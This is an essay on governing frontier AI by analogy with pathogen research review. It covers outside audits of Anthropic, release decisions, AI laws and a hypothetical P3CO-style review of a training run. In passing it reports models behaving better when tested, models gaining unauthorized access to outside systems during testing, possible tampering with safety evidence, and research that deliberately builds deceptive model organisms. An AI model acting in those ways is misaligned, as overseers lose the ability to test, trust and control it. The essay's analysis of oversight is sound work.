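The most detailed outside checks have come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI models. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents its pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports section by section.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) was low. Anthropic had argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely.

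The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their conclusion should be little comfort, because the main reason for it gets weaker as the models improve.

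Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version could therefore have reached the same overall conclusion but trusted the monitoring too much.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers said its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter any of their conclusions.

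METR got much more access for its next study, on whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could say when it had done so. METR stated its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

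The companion study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical of the February report, finding that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

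These reviews gave the public information it could not have got from Anthropic's reports alone, but they were mostly retrospective. The October review appeared three months after the date it assessed, and Anthropic kept developing and using its models in the meantime. Even when a review is mandatory, Anthropic's policy allows the outside reviewers 30 days to comment and does not require the CEO to wait for their comments. Anthropic says it hopes to have outside reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

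### Testing and restricted access: Claude Mythos 5.2

Before release, a developer's staff and outside testers try to find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The results go to the people who decide on release, but the results can be misleading. A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its August report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how models have also caused harm during testing, before release, by gaining unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

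A developer that finds dangerous abilities in a model can release it to selected users first, or permanently offer them a version that others cannot have. Anthropic did the second on November 9, 2026, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Both products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

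Anthropic's policy already described this kind of arrangement. Its protections for the weapons threshold include classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous requests) and exemptions for trusted users. A hospital laboratory studying a toxin, for example, might need answers that a filter would block for the public.

The arrangement lets defenders use abilities that would be risky to offer everyone, and Anthropic can withdraw access from a customer who abuses it. But Anthropic decides which applicants to trust, and Fable has the same underlying abilities, so its safeguards have to hold against people trying to get around them. Restricted access also doesn't prevent misuse by the developer's own staff. Under Anthropic's policy, that risk would require controls even on the CEO if AI could automate research.

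### General release and open weights

A general release gives the most people a chance to misuse a model, and developers document this decision better than any other. Anthropic releases new models with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic must also publish a risk analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly assessed. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then advises the executives who decide. According to the independent analysis, Google's framework now calls for better protection against theft of its models by insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups.

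A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then copy them and train away the safeguards. Tests of an open model therefore have to cover what a hostile user could turn it into. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They found that it stayed below the High threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed their work. None of the three companies publishes the weights of its most capable models.

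In late November 2026 Anthropic stopped releasing its most advanced new models to the general public, though no law or regulator required it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In his accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

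A pause on release reduces the danger that the public will misuse a new model. It does less to reduce the dangers of internal use, which the October METR review examined. If Anthropic keeps developing and using stronger models internally, the gap between the models outsiders can test and those the company has could widen.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A developer may also have to decide whether to publish a model's discovery. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that they told the US government first. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret.

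The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both still brought forward their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027. They also restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop new attacks.

Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms now in use, and posed no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Independent cryptographers could not check the claims because they had not seen the methods.

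Before the announcement, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive US government networks, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research (summarized by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, December 2026). The agency reportedly also wanted a small team working with the government to do any further research. The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause, so it is unclear whether they agreed to one.

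The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Two companies made them separately, which supports her argument. It also means that secrecy may delay their spread only for a limited time, though even a few months could help organizations replace vulnerable systems. They can start without knowing the details, because the replacement standards already exist.

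The companies had more options than the editors who received the H5N1 papers, because they controlled both the findings and the models that produced them. But they made the first decisions about disclosure themselves. Their frameworks focus on what a model could help users do, and include much less about who should see a dangerous discovery the company makes with its own model.

### What the law requires

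The first laws on frontier models grew partly out of the companies' own frameworks, as GovAI notes. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers any developer that offers models in the EU, wherever it is based. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
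|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Training computation that marks a frontier model | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

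The EU law has the earliest checkpoint. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the computation threshold or learning that it will, either of which can happen before training ends. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce what the law calls systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Developers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

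The EU's AI Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories write a safety framework and, by the time they release a model, give the EU's AI Office a report on its risks. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Developers do not need the office's approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can order them to restrict or withdraw a dangerous one, which is a stronger power than either state has under its new law.

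California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say whether outsiders took part in them. They also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, normally every three months, so officials may learn something about a model before the public can use it. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

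California enforces each developer's own framework, so a company can reduce its legal obligations by promising less. Developers have also begun to separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance documents apart from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the California and EU rules.

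New York came closest to setting a legal standard for release. A bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The state is also setting up an office to oversee developers.

There is still no equivalent federal law. A White House proposal would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, but Congress had not enacted it as of July, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. In September the administration instead published a voluntary accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal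 controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summarized the terms in part as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Amodei wants Congress to go further by requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, along with evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. He also wants the law to limit how fast AI can improve itself and to control the overall pace of frontier development. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on that pace by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei heads a leading developer, so he has an interest in how Congress writes such rules. But a law that bound every American developer would weaken Anthropic's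 stated reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause, at least with respect to domestic competitors.

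## Which features of pathogen review carry over to frontier models

Writers on AI looked to pathogen research for lessons years before any developer had a safety framework. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended the biologists' debate over gain-of-function results as a model for deciding what AI researchers should publish. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) compared these models with dual-use research of concern and treated the H5N1 dispute as a precedent. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) made the fullest comparison in *Catching bugs*, asking what AI regulators could learn from the Federal Select Agent Program. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) drew lessons for governing AI in science from biosecurity's access controls, publication norms and research culture.

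The rules in pathogen review about who decides and who checks carry over fairly well to frontier models, but those that depend on predicting a result or withholding a grant carry over much less well.

### A written trigger

The P3CO framework required agencies to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to produce an ePPP. Nobody defined the phrase, so officials could apply it in different ways. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), a proposal for controlling biological data that people could misuse, cites the phrase in its lessons from past oversight.

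Laws in the European Union, California and New York use the number of operations in training as a trigger, while developers' frameworks use dangerous capabilities. A developer can calculate the number of operations in advance, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A capability threshold describes the danger directly, but someone has to judge whether a model has reached it.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya found a similar trade-off in biology. The select agent list is clear, and inspectors can apply it without much specialist knowledge, but it cannot include a pathogen that nobody has made yet. They preferred Canada's system, which has a list of known dangers and also requires laboratories to assess the risks of new organisms before getting a license. An AI regulator could combine the two approaches, using computation to decide which developers need a review and capability tests to decide which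 safeguards they need.

A written trigger carries over well if the developer does not control the wording. A university could not rewrite the P3CO definition, but Anthropic issued five versions of its own policy between February and July 2026, three of which revised an existing capability threshold. In July it specified that steady overall AI progress would not meet its threshold for automated research, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It explained that the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway acceleration. That reason is defensible, but it would be more convincing from someone who did not have to comply with the threshold.

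An outside body would have to work quickly, though. The U.S. government promises to review its July 2026 pathogen policy at least every four years, which would be far too slow for AI.

The federal government has begun to set one AI trigger itself. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order President Trump signed in June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing models with advanced cyber abilities. It does not cover biological risks. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass them, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

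### Review before the work starts

When the NSABB first saw the H5N1 papers, the altered viruses already existed, and the board concluded that review should begin earlier. For AI, that would mean reviewing a large training run before it begins. Early review can affect what scientists do. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, the Federal Select Agent Program had prevented about ten experiments in its restricted category by late 2021.

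Frontier models are difficult to review in advance because nobody may know which dangerous abilities a model will have until after training. A virologist who wants to make a virus more transmissible can name that trait in her proposal, but a developer usually wants a model that is better at almost everything, and the dangerous abilities develop along with the useful ones.

In 2010 the National Research Council concluded that it would be many decades before regulators could predict a pathogen's dangerous traits from its genetic sequence with enough certainty. Anderson-Samways and Acharya thought AI abilities might be just as hard to predict.

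Anthropic's experience supports them. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so tests had to show that a model would stay below a threshold even if its effective computation (computing power combined with more efficient methods) grew six times. In its notes on later versions, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its techniques could not predict this with confidence, so staff had relied partly on rough predictions. The company dropped the fixed number in October 2024. Even a reliable sixfold buffer would not cover the ninefold gain that Anthropic uses to illustrate a normal year's progress.

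This difference is serious, but pathogen research has surprises too, as Fouchier's ferret experiments and the mousepox study showed. AI developers also have an advantage over virologists, because they can save and test copies of a model partway through training. A reviewer could therefore approve a training run in stages, allowing more training only after each set of tests. Some abilities may appear only after the developer adds tools or further training, so the model would need another review before anyone used it widely.

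### A reviewer with no stake in the answer

NIAID decided which of the proposals it wanted to fund would be referred for outside review. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* concludes from this that a reviewer should be a neutral arbiter, "neither adversarial to scientists nor made up of their patrons." The conflict of interest is greater at an AI company, which pays for the work, carries it out, earns money from the result and judges whether it is safe.

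Anthropic says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must submit safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough. That would take both referral and review away from the developer, which is more than the P3CO framework did for funding agencies. For now, Anthropic chooses its own reviewers with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It excludes organizations with a financial stake in Anthropic and those whose revenue and success depend entirely on working with such companies.

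Independent reviewers also need access to the model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, would not get to test the two companies' new systems. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. NIH could refuse to fund a scientist who withheld information, but a tester that relies on voluntary access has no similar way to make a developer cooperate.

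In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that in federal testing, the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu proposed adding assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Adding an assessor would take more time, but it could catch errors that nobody outside the agencies can see now.

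### Developers that do not need a grant

Most pathogen reviewers got their power from federal funding, so privately funded laboratories could ignore them. Review of frontier AI could not rely on the same power, because developers raise money from investors and customers, and a rule that only withheld research grants would barely affect them.

The Federal Select Agent Program is a better model because a statute requires everyone who holds a listed agent to register, whoever pays for the work. By 2016, when about 300 entities were registered, the program had suspended or revoked the registrations of about ten. Anderson-Samways and Acharya interviewed three former CDC officials who thought this licensing was very effective. Those officials may be inclined to think well of their own program, and we can't tell from the suspensions how many accidents it prevented. Still, the regulator was able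 to stop people from working, which no AI testing body in the United States can do now.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest requiring a similar license to train the highest-risk models, but not smaller ones. They note that Congress created the pathogen program only after terrorist incidents, and that strict AI rules might also have to wait for a "warning shot." The June 2026 order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. For now, the legal duties come from the European Union and the states. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that how California carries out its law will matter for the rest of the country and abroad.

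The small number of frontier developers makes licensing more practical. The select agent program had 226 registered entities in 2023, while a frontier AI regulator might start with fewer than ten companies and could station inspectors at each. Finding the inspectors would be harder. Anderson-Samways and Acharya judged that the pathogen program's inspectors mostly had adequate expertise but needed more training to keep up with research. They doubted that a government could hire AI experts as easily, given what companies pay. Because there are so few developers, many of the people who best understand the newest models also work for the companies under review.

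### Weighing risk against benefit

Estimates of the chance that a flu laboratory would start a pandemic differed by a factor of about 40 million. Comparing an altered virus with its natural parent was more useful. AI reviewers can similarly try to estimate the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, or they can ask how much the model adds to what people can already do.

Researchers address the second question with uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with an AI model and without it, for example with only the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains why such studies are difficult when the task is making a biological weapon. The researchers could break national security laws or weapons treaties, and publishing the results could create an information hazard. They often use harmless substitutes instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria,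 but the results are hard to apply to weapons, just as flu researchers had trouble applying results from ferrets to people.

Comparisons can also hide a growing danger. If every new model is only 10% more dangerous than the best one already available, each release adds little, but after ten releases the danger is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1^10). Casagrande proposed a common risk limit for natural and altered viruses. Applying the same idea to AI would help, because reviewers would compare every model with the same limit instead of with its latest rival. Anthropic does part of this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

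The benefits of AI are easier to see than those of pathogen research, because people already use earlier models and can report what they gained. But much of the benefit goes to the developer as revenue, and the people who would suffer from an accident may not be its customers. A fair review would have to consider benefits to the public separately from those to the company.

### Conditions that someone checks

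EcoHealth's grant conditions included a limit on virus growth, but NIH received the relevant report almost two years late and never saw the original notebooks. AI developers make similar promises when they describe a model's safeguards. Anthropic says it will keep its practices in line with its Risk Reports or disclose important changes, generally in a later report. Those reports come every three to six months, so outsiders might not learn that a safeguard had lapsed until months later. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

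Checking should be easier for AI development than for pathogen research because so much of the work leaves digital records. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical development work and search them for problems. If an outside inspector could see those logs as the work went on, the developer could not leave the original records with somebody else, as EcoHealth did.

However, a frontier model might tamper with the evidence used to inspect it, which a virus cannot do. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers across the industry consider the possibility that their models have manipulated key evidence about their own safety. An inspector would therefore need some records that the model could not alter.

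Conditions also fail once other people have copies of the weights. Pathogens can spread beyond recall too, but copying weights takes no laboratory skill. Running a large model still takes powerful computers, but publishing its weights can't be undone, so that is the step that most needs prior review. Security against theft also has to be in place before training ends, because one successful theft is enough to lose control of the weights.

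### Local committees

Audits of biosafety committees found missing minutes and poor accident reporting, but revealed little about whether the committees made good decisions. AI companies have internal groups with a similar role, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. They know the work well and can act quickly, but they belong to the organization that wants to proceed with it.

AI also has ethics committees, which grew out of research on human subjects. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists three set up outside the official American system, at Microsoft Research in 2013, Google DeepMind in 2019 and Stanford University in 2020. The official committees, called institutional review boards, protect the people who take part in a study. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) contrasts these boards with a rule at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference,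 that asked authors to consider the wider effects of their research. According to *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on the misuse of language technology, reviewers rarely examined those effects in machine learning.

The Stanford board was an attempt to fill that gap. Researchers could not receive money from a major AI grant program at the university until they had completed an ethics and society review (Bernstein and colleagues, *ESR*, 2021). The panel often raised concerns about dual use and harms to minority groups. Of the researchers who answered surveys or gave interviews, 58% felt that the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

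These results are encouraging, but the researchers were describing their own experience, and nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had skipped the review. The method also relied on withholding a grant. A company could withhold computing time instead. A safety committee would have real power over a training run if it had to approve each large allocation, but not if it only advised the chief executive.

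Biosafety committees must also have two members from outside the institution. An AI company could easily copy that rule if the outside members signed confidentiality agreements. Anthropic instead shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can anonymously report violations of its policy. That helps employees criticize the company honestly, but employees often own shares in their company and have a personal interest in its success.

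### Pauses with an exit rule

Both federal halts to pathogen research overran their deadlines, which hurt the scientists whose work was stopped while officials wrote new rules. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 shows that a developer can stop much faster, but the company alone decided when to resume. A better rule for ending a pause would combine a fixed date with tests judged by someone other than the developer.

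Pausing a training run is technically simpler than closing a laboratory, because a developer can save the model and continue later, with no infected animals to look after. But an AI company that stops alone may lose customers and investors to competitors that continue. When leading flu researchers kept to a voluntary moratorium for about a year in 2012, they mainly risked publishing their papers late.

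*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by a person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defends the decision to drop the company's unconditional promise. The company had always kept the right to revise its commitments, but readers easily mistook the policy for "binding ourselves to the mast". A company's promise to pause is weak if the company can change it when it becomes hard to keep. A law could hold all domestic competitors to the same pause, but not foreign ones. Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, identify the same limit in American controls on pathogen research.

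Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest that governments might slow or pause AI development until they can assess the risks reliably. This has the same weakness as the 2014 and 2025 halts, because nobody knows how long the necessary research would take. If researchers can learn about some dangers only by studying more capable models, the condition for ending the pause might never be met. Officials would need to name the tests they were waiting for and say what would happen if those tests were not ready by the planned end date.

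### A 90-day review when models appear every few weeks

The new pathogen review panel is supposed to make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. A flu project that lasts several years can accommodate that delay. For AI, the length of review is already disputed. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a rejected draft of the June order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

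Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six weeks. If each one needed a 90-day review, the developer would have about two models under review at any time (90 ÷ 42), and each would be two generations old when its review ended. With a 30-day review, there would usually be one or none. But a shorter review does not make the tests any quicker, and hurried reviewers might miss an ability that takes weeks to discover.

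Reviewers could avoid some of this by assessing a family of models together. Anthropic suggests that a single analysis could cover a broad category, so developers would not need a new one for each release. The panel could spend 90 days on the first model and its safeguards, then approve minor updates within days if tests showed they stayed within agreed limits. Only models that exceeded those limits would need another full review. This resembles the lighter review of low-risk experiments in NIH's draft biosafety policy.

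### Withholding results

The NSABB advised two journals to remove details from the H5N1 papers, but the government never found a workable way to give those details to scientists who needed them. AI developers can restrict access to a model much more easily, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5.2, because they can withdraw a customer's access later, whereas nobody can take back a method once a scientist has read it.

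Researchers proposed such arrangements before they were common. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested sharing some results only with organizations that met certain security and ethics standards. In *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) pointed out that AI researchers already make several separate choices about what to share and how widely to promote it. AI researchers therefore have more options than the NSABB had in 2012.

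Someone still has to decide who counts as trusted. Liu complained that the June order gave no public criteria for choosing the partners who would get early access to powerful models, and suggested that a federal standards agency publish some. The government finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released the text by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That left companies with no public standard to meet if they wanted access and no clear grounds for objecting if they were left out.

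Reviewers also have to be careful with their own findings. The National Research Council advised against building a system to predict dangerous pathogens from genetic sequences, partly because the same system could help someone design such a pathogen. Anderson-Samways and Acharya see a similar danger in public tests of harmful AI behavior, because a hostile developer could train a model to score as badly as possible on them. The public could still learn who tested a model, how long they had and what they concluded, without seeing the test.

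In the survey behind *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), AI researchers who knew more about AI safety, or thought it more important, were more likely to support review before publication. Voluntary restrictions may therefore work best with researchers who already worry about misuse.

### A training run under P3CO-style review

Suppose a company wants to train a successor to its best model with five times as much computation. It agrees to follow the steps of the P3CO framework, with an outside panel in place of the health department's group. The company's technical staff would first judge whether the plan was sound. Someone would then decide whether to refer the plan to the panel, which would consider it against the framework's eight criteria. The table shows what evidence the panel would have before training began.

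| Step or criterion | Evidence available | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Referral: could the run produce a dangerous ability? | Planned computation; tests of the current model; small trial runs | A reliable forecast of new abilities |
| Scientifically sound | Trial runs and the team's record | An outside check, if the methods are secret |
| Credible source of danger | What existing models already help people do | What the new model would add |
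| Benefits justify risks | How people use current models | The size of the future benefits and risks |
| No safer method | Results from smaller or more specialized models | Whether those models could do the same job |
| Safe and secure workplace | Security tests, access records, past incidents | Whether defenses would hold against the new model |
| Responsible communication | A written plan for release and for dangerous findings | Whether the plan would survive competition |
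| Funding that permits oversight | None, because the company pays | An outside body with power over the money |
| Ethically justifiable | Arguments and public consultation | Consent from the people who would bear the risk |

The first difficulty would be deciding which projects to refer to the panel. A trigger based on computation would be clear, because the company knows how much it plans to use. If the trigger were a "reasonably anticipated" dangerous ability, honest experts could disagree about whether a project met it, as they did about viruses. Even tests of a finished model may not settle the question. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached one of its research thresholds was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked. The panel should therefore use computation to decide referrals and leave the debate about abilities to the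 review itself.

The panel's best evidence would be about the company. The panel could inspect the company's computer security, interview staff about earlier incidents, and read the plan for responding if a test went badly. These checks resemble the P3CO criteria on safe laboratories and responsible communication, and the panel could make them before training starts.

The panel would know much less about the model. It could extrapolate from trial runs, but a smooth trend in general performance might not reveal when the model would become able to help with a weapon. The panel would have the same trouble predicting benefits. A company might argue that the new model would speed up medical research, and the panel could ask whether a smaller model trained for medicine would do as well. That comparison would probably be the most useful part of the benefit review, because the company could test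 it.

A strict reading of the framework would rule out the run, because a proposal had to meet every criterion and a company spending its own money could not meet the one on funding. The panel would need a license or a contract in place of the grant.

With that in place, a sensible recommendation would be to allow the run with conditions. The company might have to stop for outside tests when training had used twice as much computation as the old model's training did, and again at four times as much. It could not use the new model in its own research until the panel had seen the final results. If a test found a dangerous ability, the company would keep the weights secure and suspend training until the panel had reviewed new safeguards.

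In pathogen review, the final decision belonged to the funder, NIH, which could ignore the P3CO group's advice but was separate from the scientists who wanted the money. In this example, the company that wanted to do the run would receive the advice and make the decision itself. Without a law or binding contract, its chief executive could start the run the same day the reviewers recommended against it.

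### Building harmful models in order to study them

Some AI safety research resembles gain-of-function work more closely than ordinary product development does. Researchers deliberately give a model a harmful trait, such as a tendency to deceive, to study how the trait arises and whether safety methods remove it. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists use. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) argued that the field had almost no strong evidence about the most worrying failures, and that clear demonstrations would also help companies and governments agree on what to do.

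Critics have replied that virologists used the same arguments to defend gain-of-function research. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, a forum post whose author was openly unsure of the answer, asked whether AI research needed similar limits. Hubinger and colleagues considered the danger themselves and said that the models of the time were too weak to do serious damage, that they would modify existing models instead of training stronger ones, and that the risk was limited as long as nobody released the results. They also recommended starting early, with the smallest models that could show the problem.

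That last recommendation is the same idea as using a harmless strain when it can answer the question, and it is the best part of their case. A small model that deceives a weak overseer in a closed test will not cause a disaster. But the claim about capability holds less well now. In 2023 the best models still failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and operate independently. By 2026 developers were reporting that models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing. Hubinger and colleagues recommended revisiting these concerns as the research progressed, and there is now good reason to do so.

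Experiments that make a strong model more dangerous need more scrutiny. OpenAI had good reason to try to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before releasing its weights, because anyone who downloaded the model could try the same thing. But the experiment also briefly created the kind of system that the company did not want others to have.

Researchers mostly judge such risks themselves. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that a training method meant to make models more consistent can strengthen some kinds of bad behavior. In one paragraph, its authors call the risk of someone exploiting the finding "modest" and judge the value to defenders to be much greater. They may well be right, since an attacker would first have to train a model to misbehave. But people who choose to do risky work are likely to be those who worry about it least, and they have a reason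 to want it to continue.

A local committee would suit most of this research. It could quickly approve experiments on small, isolated models, and ask for stronger containment if the model was more capable or had internet access. Only experiments that increased dangerous abilities in a frontier model would need review by an outside panel. This system would resemble the biosafety levels and spare most researchers a 90-day wait.

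### The case against borrowing from biology

One objection is that the category of gain-of-function research does not carry over to AI. Only a small part of biology tries to make pathogens more dangerous, so a government can restrict that part without restricting the rest. But almost every large training run is meant to give a model new or stronger abilities. If "gain of function" was too broad a phrase for biology, it is too broad to be useful for AI, and a ban as loosely worded as the July 2026 policy could cover the whole industry. This is a good argument against copying the definitions, but it does not address who should apply them.

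*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that fields such as biosecurity, cryptography and computer security differ so much in what they disclose that there is no reason to assume any one field's publication rules would suit AI. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing AI with several fields and looking for ways in which AI differs from all of them. The cryptography findings of December 2026 show why one field's rules may not suit another. Organizations can replace a weak code once they know about it, so telling them early may protect them, but people cannot quickly gain immunity to a virus when somebody publishes a way to alter it.

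An analogy can also make an existing opinion seem better supported than it is. Anderson-Samways and Acharya admit that some of their lessons are not based on evidence from the select agent program. These lessons are proposals that AI experts already had reason to favor, and the program offers a model for them. Readers who already want AI licensing will notice the program's inspections, while opponents will notice complaints that the rules hindered research on defenses against biological weapons, though the evidence for those complaints is also mixed.

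The most damaging objection is that pathogen review may not have worked. Nobody has shown that any of these reviews prevented a pandemic, and serious accidents are too rare for a simple count to show whether review works. An AI company could set up a committee, a form and a list of eight criteria, and appear well supervised without being any safer.

But the unchecked referrals, late reports and missed deadlines were plain failures, regardless of how many disasters pathogen review prevented. AI companies and governments can avoid these mistakes even if they reject the rest of the comparison. They can also run a test that biologists never ran, by giving the same safety reports to two panels that do not consult each other and publishing how often the panels disagree.
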